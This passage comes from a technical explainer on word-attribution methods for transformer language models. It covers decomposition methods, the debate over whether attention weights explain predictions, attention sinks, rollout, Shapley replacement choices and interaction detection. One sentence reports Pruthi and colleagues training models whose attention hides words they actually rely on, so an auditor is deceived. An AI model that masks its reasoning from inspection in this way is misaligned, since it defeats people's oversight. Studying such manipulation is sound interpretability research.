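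These shares measure how much of a hidden state comes from each word, but not whether a word supports or opposes a particular output. ALTI-Logit, a 2023 extension, connects them to that output's logit. It first splits the logit into what each attention block and feed-forward network added, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. ALTI-Logit then divides the attention blocks' part among the input tokens, again holding the attention weights and standard deviations constant. It doesn't trace the feed-forward networks' part back to words, so the word scores alone don't add up to the logit.

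DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes the feed-forward networks. It stores each hidden state as separate vectors, one for each input token, that add up to the full hidden state. With the attention weights and standard deviations held constant, attention and layer normalization can process each vector separately, but an activation function can't, because its effect depends on the vectors' sum. DecompX therefore multiplies every token's part by the ratio of the function's output to its input. If "not" contributes 3 and "bad" contributes −1 to an input of 2, and the function turns 2 into 1.95, both parts shrink by 2.5%. At the end, each token has a positive or negative score for every class.

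Once all these quantities are constants, the model is linear in its embeddings. LRP with the same constants would then give each token the same score as DecompX, except for differences in how the methods treat the linear layers' bias terms. The methods differ mainly in memory use and the number of passes they need. For a text of 100 tokens, DecompX stores 10,000 vectors at each layer instead of 100, but it can explain every possible output from one forward pass. LRP needs less memory but a separate backward pass for each output.

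### A comparison on six language models

Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit, LRP with fixed attention weights and AttnLRP on a task where grammar suggests which word should matter. The model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb in about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Every sentence had at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The researchers used each method to explain the difference between the logits for the two verb forms, but only when the model chose correctly.

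The table shows how often part of the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. "Gradient" scores each token by the size of its gradient, and "random" assigns scores by chance.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP, fixed weights | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
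| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP did best on the Llama models and ALTI-Logit did best on the GPT-2 models. Plain gradients matched AttnLRP on BERT-base but were close to random on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between model families with mostly similar components, so a good result on one family is weak evidence about another. Two of the researchers had also worked on AttnLRP, but the test was probably not designed to favor it, since ALTI-Logit outperformed it on GPT-2.

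Mislabeled answers in such a test can change a method's score substantially. An earlier evaluation of ALTI-Logit marked the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. Its measure is 1 when the marked subject ranks first, ½ when it ranks second, and so on. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 with the correct subjects marked.

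The test also assumes that the models relied on the subject. This is plausible for most examples, because the models chose the right verb form in 92% to 97% of the sentences despite the misleading nouns. But a determiner such as "these" can also reveal the subject's number, and BERT could see the words after the verb. A method that correctly gave high scores to such words would score lower on the test. This may be one reason why only about 41% of the positive relevance fell on the subject, even in the best case.

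## Are attention weights a measure of importance?

An attention weight is the share that one token position takes from another when an attention head updates a hidden state. To compute the weights for "bad" in "The film was not bad", a head multiplies the hidden state at "bad" by a learned matrix to get a vector called a query, and the hidden state at every position by a second matrix to get keys. Each position's score is the dot product of its key with the query, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. Softmax then turns the scores into weights. If the scores are 2 for "not", 1 for "bad" and 0 for the other words, the weights are about 0.56 for "not", 0.21 for "bad" and 0.08 for each of the others. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, called values.

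A large attention weight doesn't show what the value vector contained or whether it affected the prediction. The weights are easy to read as importance scores because the model computes them anyway and because, like percentages, they are never negative and add up to a fixed total, in this case one.

### The dispute over recurrent classifiers

Most of the dispute concerns an older design in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions, a single attention layer takes a weighted average of its hidden states, and a final layer makes a prediction from that average. This design has only one set of attention weights, so researchers don't have to choose which layer or head to examine.

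Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested such models on text classification, question answering and judging how two sentences relate. They first compared the weights with other importance scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out scores, depending on the dataset and the predicted class. Irrelevant words may have added noise to these rankings, but gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation between attention and gradients was higher, at 0.48 to 0.84.

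Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative film review, the model gave "waste" a high weight, but shuffling the weights at random changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01. For the same review, they found a set that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and gave essentially the same prediction. Such alternatives were common, though not for patients whom a model had classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in their records strongly indicated the diagnosis.

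For example, suppose the network has already combined "not" and "bad" in the toy sentence, so that the hidden state at either word alone would give a score of +1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a score of +1, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Neither set shows that the prediction depends on both words.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the weights identified the most important hidden states, which is a lower standard than identifying the most important words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and ran the final layer again. Removing the state with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in models that applied attention to whole sentences, for 84% to 90% of the test texts, neither removal changed the predicted class.

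They then removed states in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, and repeated the test with the states ranked by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Without such mixing, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results, and suggests that the mixing is much of the reason attention weights measure importance poorly.

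Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence of weak correlations but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A trained model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Even if other weights could lead to the same prediction, the original ones might still be one valid explanation among several.

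Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

1. Replace the learned weights with equal ones. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so attention was hardly needed and changing it could reveal little. For diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
2. Train the model several times from different random starting values. If the weights vary widely anyway, finding different ones is less surprising. They were stable for short film reviews but varied considerably for patients without diabetes.
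3. Give the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, and see whether they help it predict the label.
4. Train a second model to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. One set of parameters now has to work for every text.

The fourth test succeeded on all four remaining datasets, though the weights usually couldn't differ as much as Jain and Wallace's without affecting the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore agreed that researchers shouldn't treat attention as the only true explanation of a prediction. The table shows the F1 scores from the third test, including those with weights from the second model.

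| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. However, another network's success in using these weights doesn't show that the original model relied on those words.

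Bastings and Filippova consider the dispute largely unnecessary. A developer who wants to know which input words mattered can use gradients, relevance propagation or word removal, which address that question directly. Researchers were judging attention by its agreement with gradients, so they could have used the gradients instead. Attention needs no backward pass, but computing a gradient takes only one such pass and one line of code. Bastings and Filippova accept that attention can be useful for other purposes, such as studying what individual heads do or helping people complete a task faster.

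Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to give little attention to a chosen set of words while still relying on them. An auditor who looked only at the attention weights could wrongly conclude that the model didn't use those words.

### What a weight leaves out

The output of an attention head is a sum of vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so a very short vector contributes little even when its weight is large. For example, a vector of length 0.1 with a weight of 0.8 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a vector of length 2 with a weight of only 0.2 contributes one of length 0.4, which is five times as long.

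*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found that vector length matters as well as attention weight in BERT. Many of BERT's heads give large weights to the separator token, which marks the boundary between two passages. But the larger the weight on this token, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so its actual contribution was small. BERT also had shorter vectors for common words, while its attention weights showed almost no relationship with word frequency. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector accounts for these differences in length, but the result still doesn't show whether later layers used the vector.

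Weights also can't be negative. In the toy model, "bad" alone lowers the score by 2, but an attention weight can't show that a word opposes the prediction. The weights also don't depend on which output the user wants to explain. A classifier has the same weights for a review whether the user asks what supported "positive" or "negative".

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports attention weights for prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. Among the prompts where the model was most likely to fail, the words "Do not" received an average weight of 0.006 both when it obeyed and when it failed. The forbidden word received 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. These are averages over many heads, so they could hide differences in a few.

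### Attention sinks

In large language models, much of the attention goes to tokens with little meaning, which researchers call attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. A common explanation is that softmax forces the weights to add up to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

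Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured the effect in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They translated 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo, and recorded how much attention each source token received. Special tokens, mainly the end-of-sentence marker, received 78% to 87% of the total. Punctuation received about 3% and language tags about 2%, leaving 9% to 17% for other words. A later passage in the paper puts the language tags' share at 40% to 45%, which contradicts these figures, so the exact split is uncertain.

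Mutisya and Mugane suggest removing the special tokens, tags and punctuation, then rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. If "not" has a weight of 0.12, "bad" has 0.06, the other three words share 0.02 and the end marker has 0.80, the rescaled weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This makes the pattern among the words easier to see but doesn't show that the pattern measures importance. It also hides how little weight the head originally gave the words.

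Removing sinks can also discard useful information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. Some have a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to them adds almost nothing. Others have a value vector of normal length and send the same information to many positions. The two kinds have similar attention weights, but removing the contributions of the second kind changed the model's final hidden states, while removing those of the first barely did. Language models may also have both kinds, but these experiments didn't test that.

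### Following attention through the layers

A transformer has many layers of attention, and the weights in a late layer refer to hidden states that are already mixtures. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace these weights back to the input. The program first averages the weights over all the heads in a layer to get a table, W. Because each position also keeps its old hidden state, the program mixes W equally with the identity matrix I, which represents every position keeping its own information:

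A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

Rollout then multiplies the tables from successive layers, as ALTI does. For example, if the position of "bad" gives a weight of 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself, its shares in A are 0.4 and 0.6, the same as in the ALTI example. ALTI estimates its shares from the vectors, whereas rollout uses only the weights and assumes that half of each hidden state stays in place.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the output. It is much slower than rollout on long texts. They tested both methods on a small transformer that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. In the last layer, the raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of replacing each word, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

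The improvement was much smaller for DistilBERT on film reviews, where the correlation with gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13 with rollout and 0.14 with flow. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods favor early tokens in left-to-right models, because later positions can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention could spread information, not as an exact account of the hidden states.

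Rollout scores are also never negative and don't depend on the chosen output. Combining weights with gradients makes the scores depend on the output. The gradient measures how the score for one class would change if a weight increased, so multiplying it by the weight gives a result for that class. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, removing hidden states in order of this product often changed the prediction after slightly fewer removals than using the gradient alone. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) extends the idea to a whole transformer. It calculates a score for each attention head from relevance and gradients, then combines the scores across layers. Because it removes negative contributions, it can show which words support a class but not which oppose it.

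### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging the heads treats them all as equally informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, used an article to answer a question about a player's shortest field goal. Within the article, one head gave high weights to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others gave high weights to apparently unrelated words.

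Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for every head. The score for token i is

Σ θₕ · aₕ(i),

where aₕ(i) is the average weight that head h gives to token i while the model writes the answer. The program learns the coefficients in three steps:

1. Take 2,000 example texts and the model's answers to them.
2. For each one, create 32 altered versions by blocking attention to a random half of the tokens, on average, and record the probability of the original answer.
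3. Choose coefficients for which the total score of the remaining tokens best predicts these probabilities, after converting them to a logarithmic scale.

This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once for each model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single forward pass, even when the program has to recompute the attention weights because a fast implementation of attention didn't store them.

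Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models, including one that writes out its reasoning before answering. AT2 predicted the effects of removing text better than average attention or gradient size did, and about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many altered versions of each text. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Using AT2 to remove less important passages from a model's input also improved its answers to questions.

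These results show that attention weights can contain reliable information about the effects of removing text, but AT2 needs actual removals to learn which heads provide it. It therefore shares some limits with other removal methods. Like LIME, it assumes that the effects of removing words add up, so its scores can't reveal interactions such as the one between "not" and "bad".

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images. For each region of the image and each passage of the model's reasoning, it records each head's average attention, which gives 1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer. It uses these numbers to predict what would happen if the model couldn't attend to that region. The training examples include only cases where the model's final answer was correct, so the predictions may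 be less reliable for explaining the model's mistakes.

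## Which methods treat words as independent, and what does that hide?

A method can treat words as independent in three ways. It can assume that the words' effects on the output add up, as AT2 does. It can replace a removed word regardless of which words remain. In rationale extraction, it can select each word regardless of which others it selects. A method can make one of these assumptions without the others.

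| Method | One score per word, as if effects added up | Fills gaps without considering the remaining words | Selects each word separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP | yes | usually | – |
| Input marginalization, OLM | yes | no | – |
| Anchors | no | yes | – |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes, with a fixed baseline | – |
| LRP, AttnLRP, attention weights | yes | – | – |
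| Rationale extraction, independent draws | no | – | yes |
| Rationale extraction, recurrent selection | no | – | no |

A dash means the question doesn't apply. For example, rationale extraction trains its predictor on shortened texts, so the removed words don't need to be replaced.

### Effects that don't add up

In the toy model, adding "not" raises the score by 3 if "bad" is present and lowers it by 1 if "bad" is absent. The difference between these two effects, 4, is the size of the interaction. It can also be calculated directly from the table of scores:

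F(both) − F("not" alone) − F("bad" alone) + F(neither) = 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4.

If the effects were additive, the result would be 0. The next table lists the scores each method gave the two words in earlier sections.

| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 |
| LIME, closeness weights | 2 | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | 1 | 0 |
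| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 0 |
| LRP, "not" as a fixed weight | −1 | 2 |

None of these rows reveals the interaction, because a model without one can produce the same scores. For example, a model that scores 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise gives the full sentence the same score as the toy model, and every method that gave the toy model 1 and 0 gives this one the same scores. But "bad" alone scores −2 in the toy model and 0 in this one. The formula 3n + 2b − 4 also has no interaction, and it has the same leave-one-out scores as the toy model.

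Shapley values use every combination of words, so they don't assume that the model is additive, but averaging the results hides the interactions between words. Each word gets half of the interaction on top of its own effect, so "not" gets −1 + 2 = 1 and "bad" gets −2 + 2 = 0. Leave-one-out scores add up to 5, while the output differs from that of an empty text by only 1. Such a gap shows that some words interact, but not which ones, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel out and leave no gap.

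*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a real sentiment classifier. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that give each word one score rate both "never" and "fails" as positive. Masking "never" turns the prediction negative, so "fails" is hardly positive on its own.

Rationales and anchors avoid additive scores but reveal little about how words interact. A predictor can combine the selected words in any way, and the rationale doesn't show which way it used. The rationale "not bad" therefore looks the same as "excellent, superb", even though the first needs both words and either word of the second would be enough. An anchor shows that its words are sufficient together, but not how large their joint effect is.

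### Two ways to fill a gap

Suppose half of all texts contain both "Hong" and "Kong", and the other half contain neither. A model outputs 1 if a text contains "Kong" and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of whether it contains "Hong". Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) analyze this case in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using two abstract features instead of words.

The average output over all texts is 0.5. The output for a text with both "Hong" and "Kong" is 1, so the two words' Shapley values must add up to the difference of 0.5. Calculating these values requires the expected output when only some of the words are known. Independent replacement fills each gap according to how often the word occurs in general. Conditional replacement also takes the remaining words into account, so if "Hong" is there, it always fills in "Kong".

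| Words known | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Hong" | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Kong" | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With independent replacement, "Hong" adds nothing in either order and "Kong" always adds 0.5, so their Shapley values are 0 and 0.5. With conditional replacement, whichever word comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. Researchers usually call the first version marginal (or interventional) Shapley values and the second conditional (or observational) Shapley values.

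Janzing and colleagues argue for independent replacement. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, so measuring a word's influence means setting that input without affecting the others. Observing "Hong" is different, because we can then infer that "Kong" is there too. They consider it a flaw that conditional replacement gives "Hong" a score of 0.25 even though changing that word could never change the output. The score is still consistent with the rule that a player who contributes nothing has a Shapley value of 0, because that rule applies to the table of expected outputs, and "Hong" does change the expected output in the conditional column.

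Lundberg and Lee defined their values with conditional replacement and used independent replacement as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right definition, and they object to attempts to improve it. Aas, Jullum and Løland made one such attempt in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), which extends KernelSHAP to dependent features. They warn that assuming independence can lead to very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. Critics of independent replacement also point out that it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as "Hong" without "Kong".

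Much of the disagreement is about what the explanation is for. A second model that uses only the word "Hong" would give the same output as the first on every real text, so conditional replacement would give both models the same scores. Independent replacement would distinguish them, but only by using texts that would never occur in practice.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. For a rejected loan applicant, they recommend independent replacement, because the applicant wants to know what would change this particular model's decision. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement. That ranking was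 bound to win, however. With independent replacement, the Shapley value of a feature in a linear model is

βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where βᵢ is its coefficient, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its average. This is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves to its average.

Chen and colleagues' other example is a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. The researcher cares more about the biology than about the model, which may have picked one of several correlated genes arbitrarily. They took real data on 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. When the model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, conditional replacement found more of the 40 than independent replacement did. They also point to elastic net, a type of regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, as another way to divide importance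 among them.

Conditional replacement can even give a score to information that the model never received. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it still got a substantial score because it is correlated with the features the model used. An auditor could use this to check whether a model indirectly relies on a characteristic its developers left out, such as nationality, although Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation analyses can also do this.

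With independent replacement, a word's score also depends on how common the word is. If "Kong" occurred in 90% of texts, the average output would be 0.9 and "Kong" would get only 0.1, although the model would rely on it just as much. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes a similar case as a violation of symmetry, because two features with identical roles get different scores. Janzing and colleagues reply that the scores explain why an output differs from the average, and that a typical value contributes little to that difference. Replacing words with a mask token avoids this dependence on word frequency, but it still ignores what can be inferred about the missing words from the remaining ones.

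A method that fills in several missing words can draw their replacements together or separately. Drawing them together from one real text keeps "Hong" and "Kong" paired, while drawing each one separately can produce "Hong" without "Kong", even among the replacements themselves. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that separate draws make unrealistic inputs more common, yet the analysts in its study rated that version the clearest.

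Other researchers have tried to combine the two views. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of which features cause which others to separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. It is hard to say what that causal order would be for words in a sentence. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits each Shapley value into parts to unify the two versions.

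Researchers still disagree about whether to replace features conditionally or independently. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to independent replacement. One practical reason for this default is that conditional replacement requires the probability of any set of missing features given any set of remaining ones, which is hard to estimate. This is easier for text, because language models learn to predict missing words from context. Input marginalization and OLM use BERT to do this, but only for one gap at a time.

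### Selecting words separately

In the simpler version of rationale extraction, the program decides separately whether to keep each word, using the selector's probabilities. If "not" and "bad" both have a probability of 0.5, the program keeps both a quarter of the time, neither a quarter of the time, and only one of them half the time. Using the losses from the earlier training example (1.0 for neither word, 4.5 for "not", 9.3 for "bad" and 0.4 for both), the average loss is 3.8. Keeping both words half the time and neither the other half would give an average loss of 0.7, but separate decisions can't produce that pattern.

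Recurrent selection can make each choice depend on earlier ones. The program goes through the text from left to right, and a small recurrent network keeps track of the choices so far. If the program keeps "not" half the time, the probability of keeping "bad" might be 0.9 after keeping "not" and 0.1 after dropping it. The program would then keep both words 45% of the time, neither 45% of the time, and just one 10% of the time. The disadvantage is that it has to choose the words one after another, whereas independent draws can all happen at once.

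Lei and colleagues introduced recurrent selection because a method that selects each word independently can't favor phrases or avoid repeating a word already in the rationale. The recurrent version generally learned faster, but its final results were only slightly better. On the beer reviews, it raised precision by 1.5 percentage points for appearance, 1.3 for smell and 0.9 for palate.

A continuity penalty, the cost for every switch between kept and dropped words, coordinates neighboring words without changing how the program draws them. If neighboring words have probabilities p and q, the expected number of switches between them is

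p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

a formula that Bastings and colleagues use to calculate the penalty without sampling. Suppose "bad" has a probability of 0.9. Raising the probability of "not" from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the expected number of switches from 0.5 to 0.18, so training pushes the two probabilities together. The penalty compares only neighboring words, however. In "not at all bad", it would favor keeping "at all" as well.

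Separate draws do little harm once the probabilities approach 0 or 1. If "not" and "bad" both have a probability of 0.99, the program keeps both 98% of the time. The selector processes the whole sentence before it assigns probabilities, so it can give "bad" a high probability because "not" is there. Separate draws also don't rule out the best rationale. No mixture of masks can have a lower average loss than the best single mask, and a selector can produce any single mask by setting every probability to 0 or 1. The assumption therefore matters mainly early in training, when the program rarely samples the right words together. In the earlier example with starting probabilities of 0.25, this led the selector to keep nothing.

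### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Interaction indices extend Shapley values to groups of words. For a pair of words i and j, and a set T of other words that are present, the interaction is

F(T with both) − F(T with i) − F(T with j) + F(T).

The index averages this over all possible sets T. The Shapley interaction index gives equal total weight to each size of T, and the Banzhaf interaction index gives equal weight to each set (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*). In the toy model, "the", "film" and "was" change nothing, so the interaction is 4 for every T and both indices equal 4. For "excellent" and "superb" in the second toy model, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which is negative because the words are redundant.

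Indices also differ in whether their scores add up to the output. The ordinary Shapley values of 1 and 0, together with the interaction of 4, add up to 5, while the output is 1. The Shapley-Taylor index for pairs preserves completeness by assigning each single word only its effect on an empty text. Its scores are −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and 4 for the pair, which add up to 1.

An interaction score also depends on how the program replaces removed words. For a model that reads only one of the words "Hong" and "Kong", independent replacement correctly gives an interaction of 1 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0. Conditional replacement gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The words look redundant because they carry the same information, even though the model doesn't combine them. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* describes the same pattern for Shapley residuals,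 which measure what the individual scores fail to capture. The residuals reflect interactions in the model under independent replacement and dependence between features under conditional replacement.

Integrated Hessians apply the idea of interactions to gradients. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee developed the method, which applies integrated gradients twice, the second time to the scores from the first. For the toy model with a zero baseline, the first round gives "not" a score of −n + 2nb and "bad" a score of −2b + 2nb. The second round divides each of these scores between the two words:

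| Score being divided | Share due to "not" | Share due to "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "bad" | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The four entries add up to the output of 1, a form of completeness that Sarpong and Commey list among the method's properties. The two off-diagonal entries show an interaction, but they add up to 2 instead of 4 because the method assigns the rest of the interaction to the individual words. The method also needs a model with useful second derivatives. In the ReLU version of the toy model, the second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the kink, so a program that samples points along the path would miss the interaction.

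Hierarchical methods, such as contextual decomposition, score phrases as well as words, so a reader can see the score change from negative for "bad" to positive for "not bad". Others start with large units such as paragraphs and move to smaller ones, which takes fewer model runs on long texts. Kang and colleagues point out that those methods don't calculate interactions explicitly. A hierarchy of phrases is also awkward when two interacting words are far apart, because the smallest phrase that contains both includes everything in between.

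### Finding interactions in long texts

A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words, 161,700 groups of three and over 75 million groups of five. Methods that score every group up to a certain size therefore work only for short inputs, typically of about 20 words or other units. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, handles about 1,000 units by assuming that only a few groups matter.

SPEX describes the model's output as a sum of terms called Fourier coefficients, one for each set of words. It adds a coefficient if an even number of the set's words are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. In the toy model, the coefficients are −0.5 for the empty set, −0.5 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1 for the pair, so the output for the full sentence is −0.5 + 0.5 − 0 + 1 = 1. Only three of the 32 possible sets have a nonzero coefficient, and SPEX relies on this kind of sparsity.

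The method finds the large coefficients in four steps:

1. Run the model on masked texts that follow a planned pattern, and combine the outputs into totals. Each total is the sum of many coefficients, but because few are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat this with certain words switched from kept to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its words are among those switched.
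3. Use the pattern of sign changes to work out which words the coefficient belongs to. The switches follow an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so small errors usually do no harm.
4. Use the coefficients found so far to separate the remaining totals, and continue until the results settle.

Kang and colleagues measured how well the resulting formula predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per text. SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that give each word a single score. In a set of 128 sentences from Wikipedia articles, its top group of three sentences contained exactly those that annotators had marked as necessary to answer a question.

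They also examined an error by GPT-4o mini on an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and there is no reason to pull the lever. The model nevertheless rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

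SPEX can fail when many interactions matter, and it needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 words. That number grows with the logarithm of the length, so 1,000 words take only about 50% more runs. Its accuracy is measured on texts with about half the words randomly removed, so a good result applies mostly to heavily damaged texts and may be less informative about removing one or two words from the original. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues removed the most influential words, and SPEX again outperformed single-word methods on long inputs.

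In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of model runs about tenfold without making the explanations less faithful. They noticed that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. On average, more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one word also had coefficients among the largest. Their program runs the model on random masks, trains a set of decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy on the sentiment and image-captioning data.

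Decision trees suit this pattern because they split on one word at a time. For the toy model, a tree would first split on "not", which changes the average output, and then on "bad" within each branch. But if neither word changed the average output on its own, the tree would have no basis for splitting on either first and could miss their interaction.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on inputs including film reviews and reading passages of 256 to 512 words. It predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% more faithfully than a linear model did, depending on the number of runs. With more runs, ProxySPEX kept improving after the linear model stopped, as we would expect if the linear model's remaining error came from interactions.

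ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, also uses decision trees as a stand-in for the model. It calculates the trees' Shapley or Banzhaf interactions exactly, and much faster than ProxySPEX extracts its coefficients. Because the trees' predictions may differ from the model's outputs, ProxySHAP can estimate the interactions in that difference and add them to the trees' interactions.

The correction can make the results worse, because its random error grows quickly with group size. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. For longer inputs, the number of runs should be much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest group. For groups of three in a text of 100 words, that means far more than 10,000 runs.

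Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an older regression method, often by a factor of ten or more. It also worked with over 1,000 features. Measuring these errors requires the exact interactions, which Thies and colleagues calculated by trying every combination of features only when inputs had at most 25. Their larger tests of error used models or artificial functions whose exact interactions are easier to calculate, so those tests don't show how accurate ProxySHAP is for a language model given a long text.

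## How are words scored when the model writes a long answer?

A classifier gives one score per class, but a chatbot writes a sequence of tokens, each based on the prompt and the tokens already written, so the user must choose which part of the answer to explain. The method must also account for prompt words that affect the end of an answer only through its earlier parts.

### Choosing the target

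The simplest target is one token's logit or log-probability. For a whole response with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, the usual target is the log-probability of the full text:

log p(response) = log p(r₁ | prompt) + log p(r₂ | prompt, r₁) + …

The program keeps the original response fixed and calculates that response's probability under each altered prompt, so it never has to compare different responses. To explain one sentence of the response, it adds up only the probability terms for that sentence.

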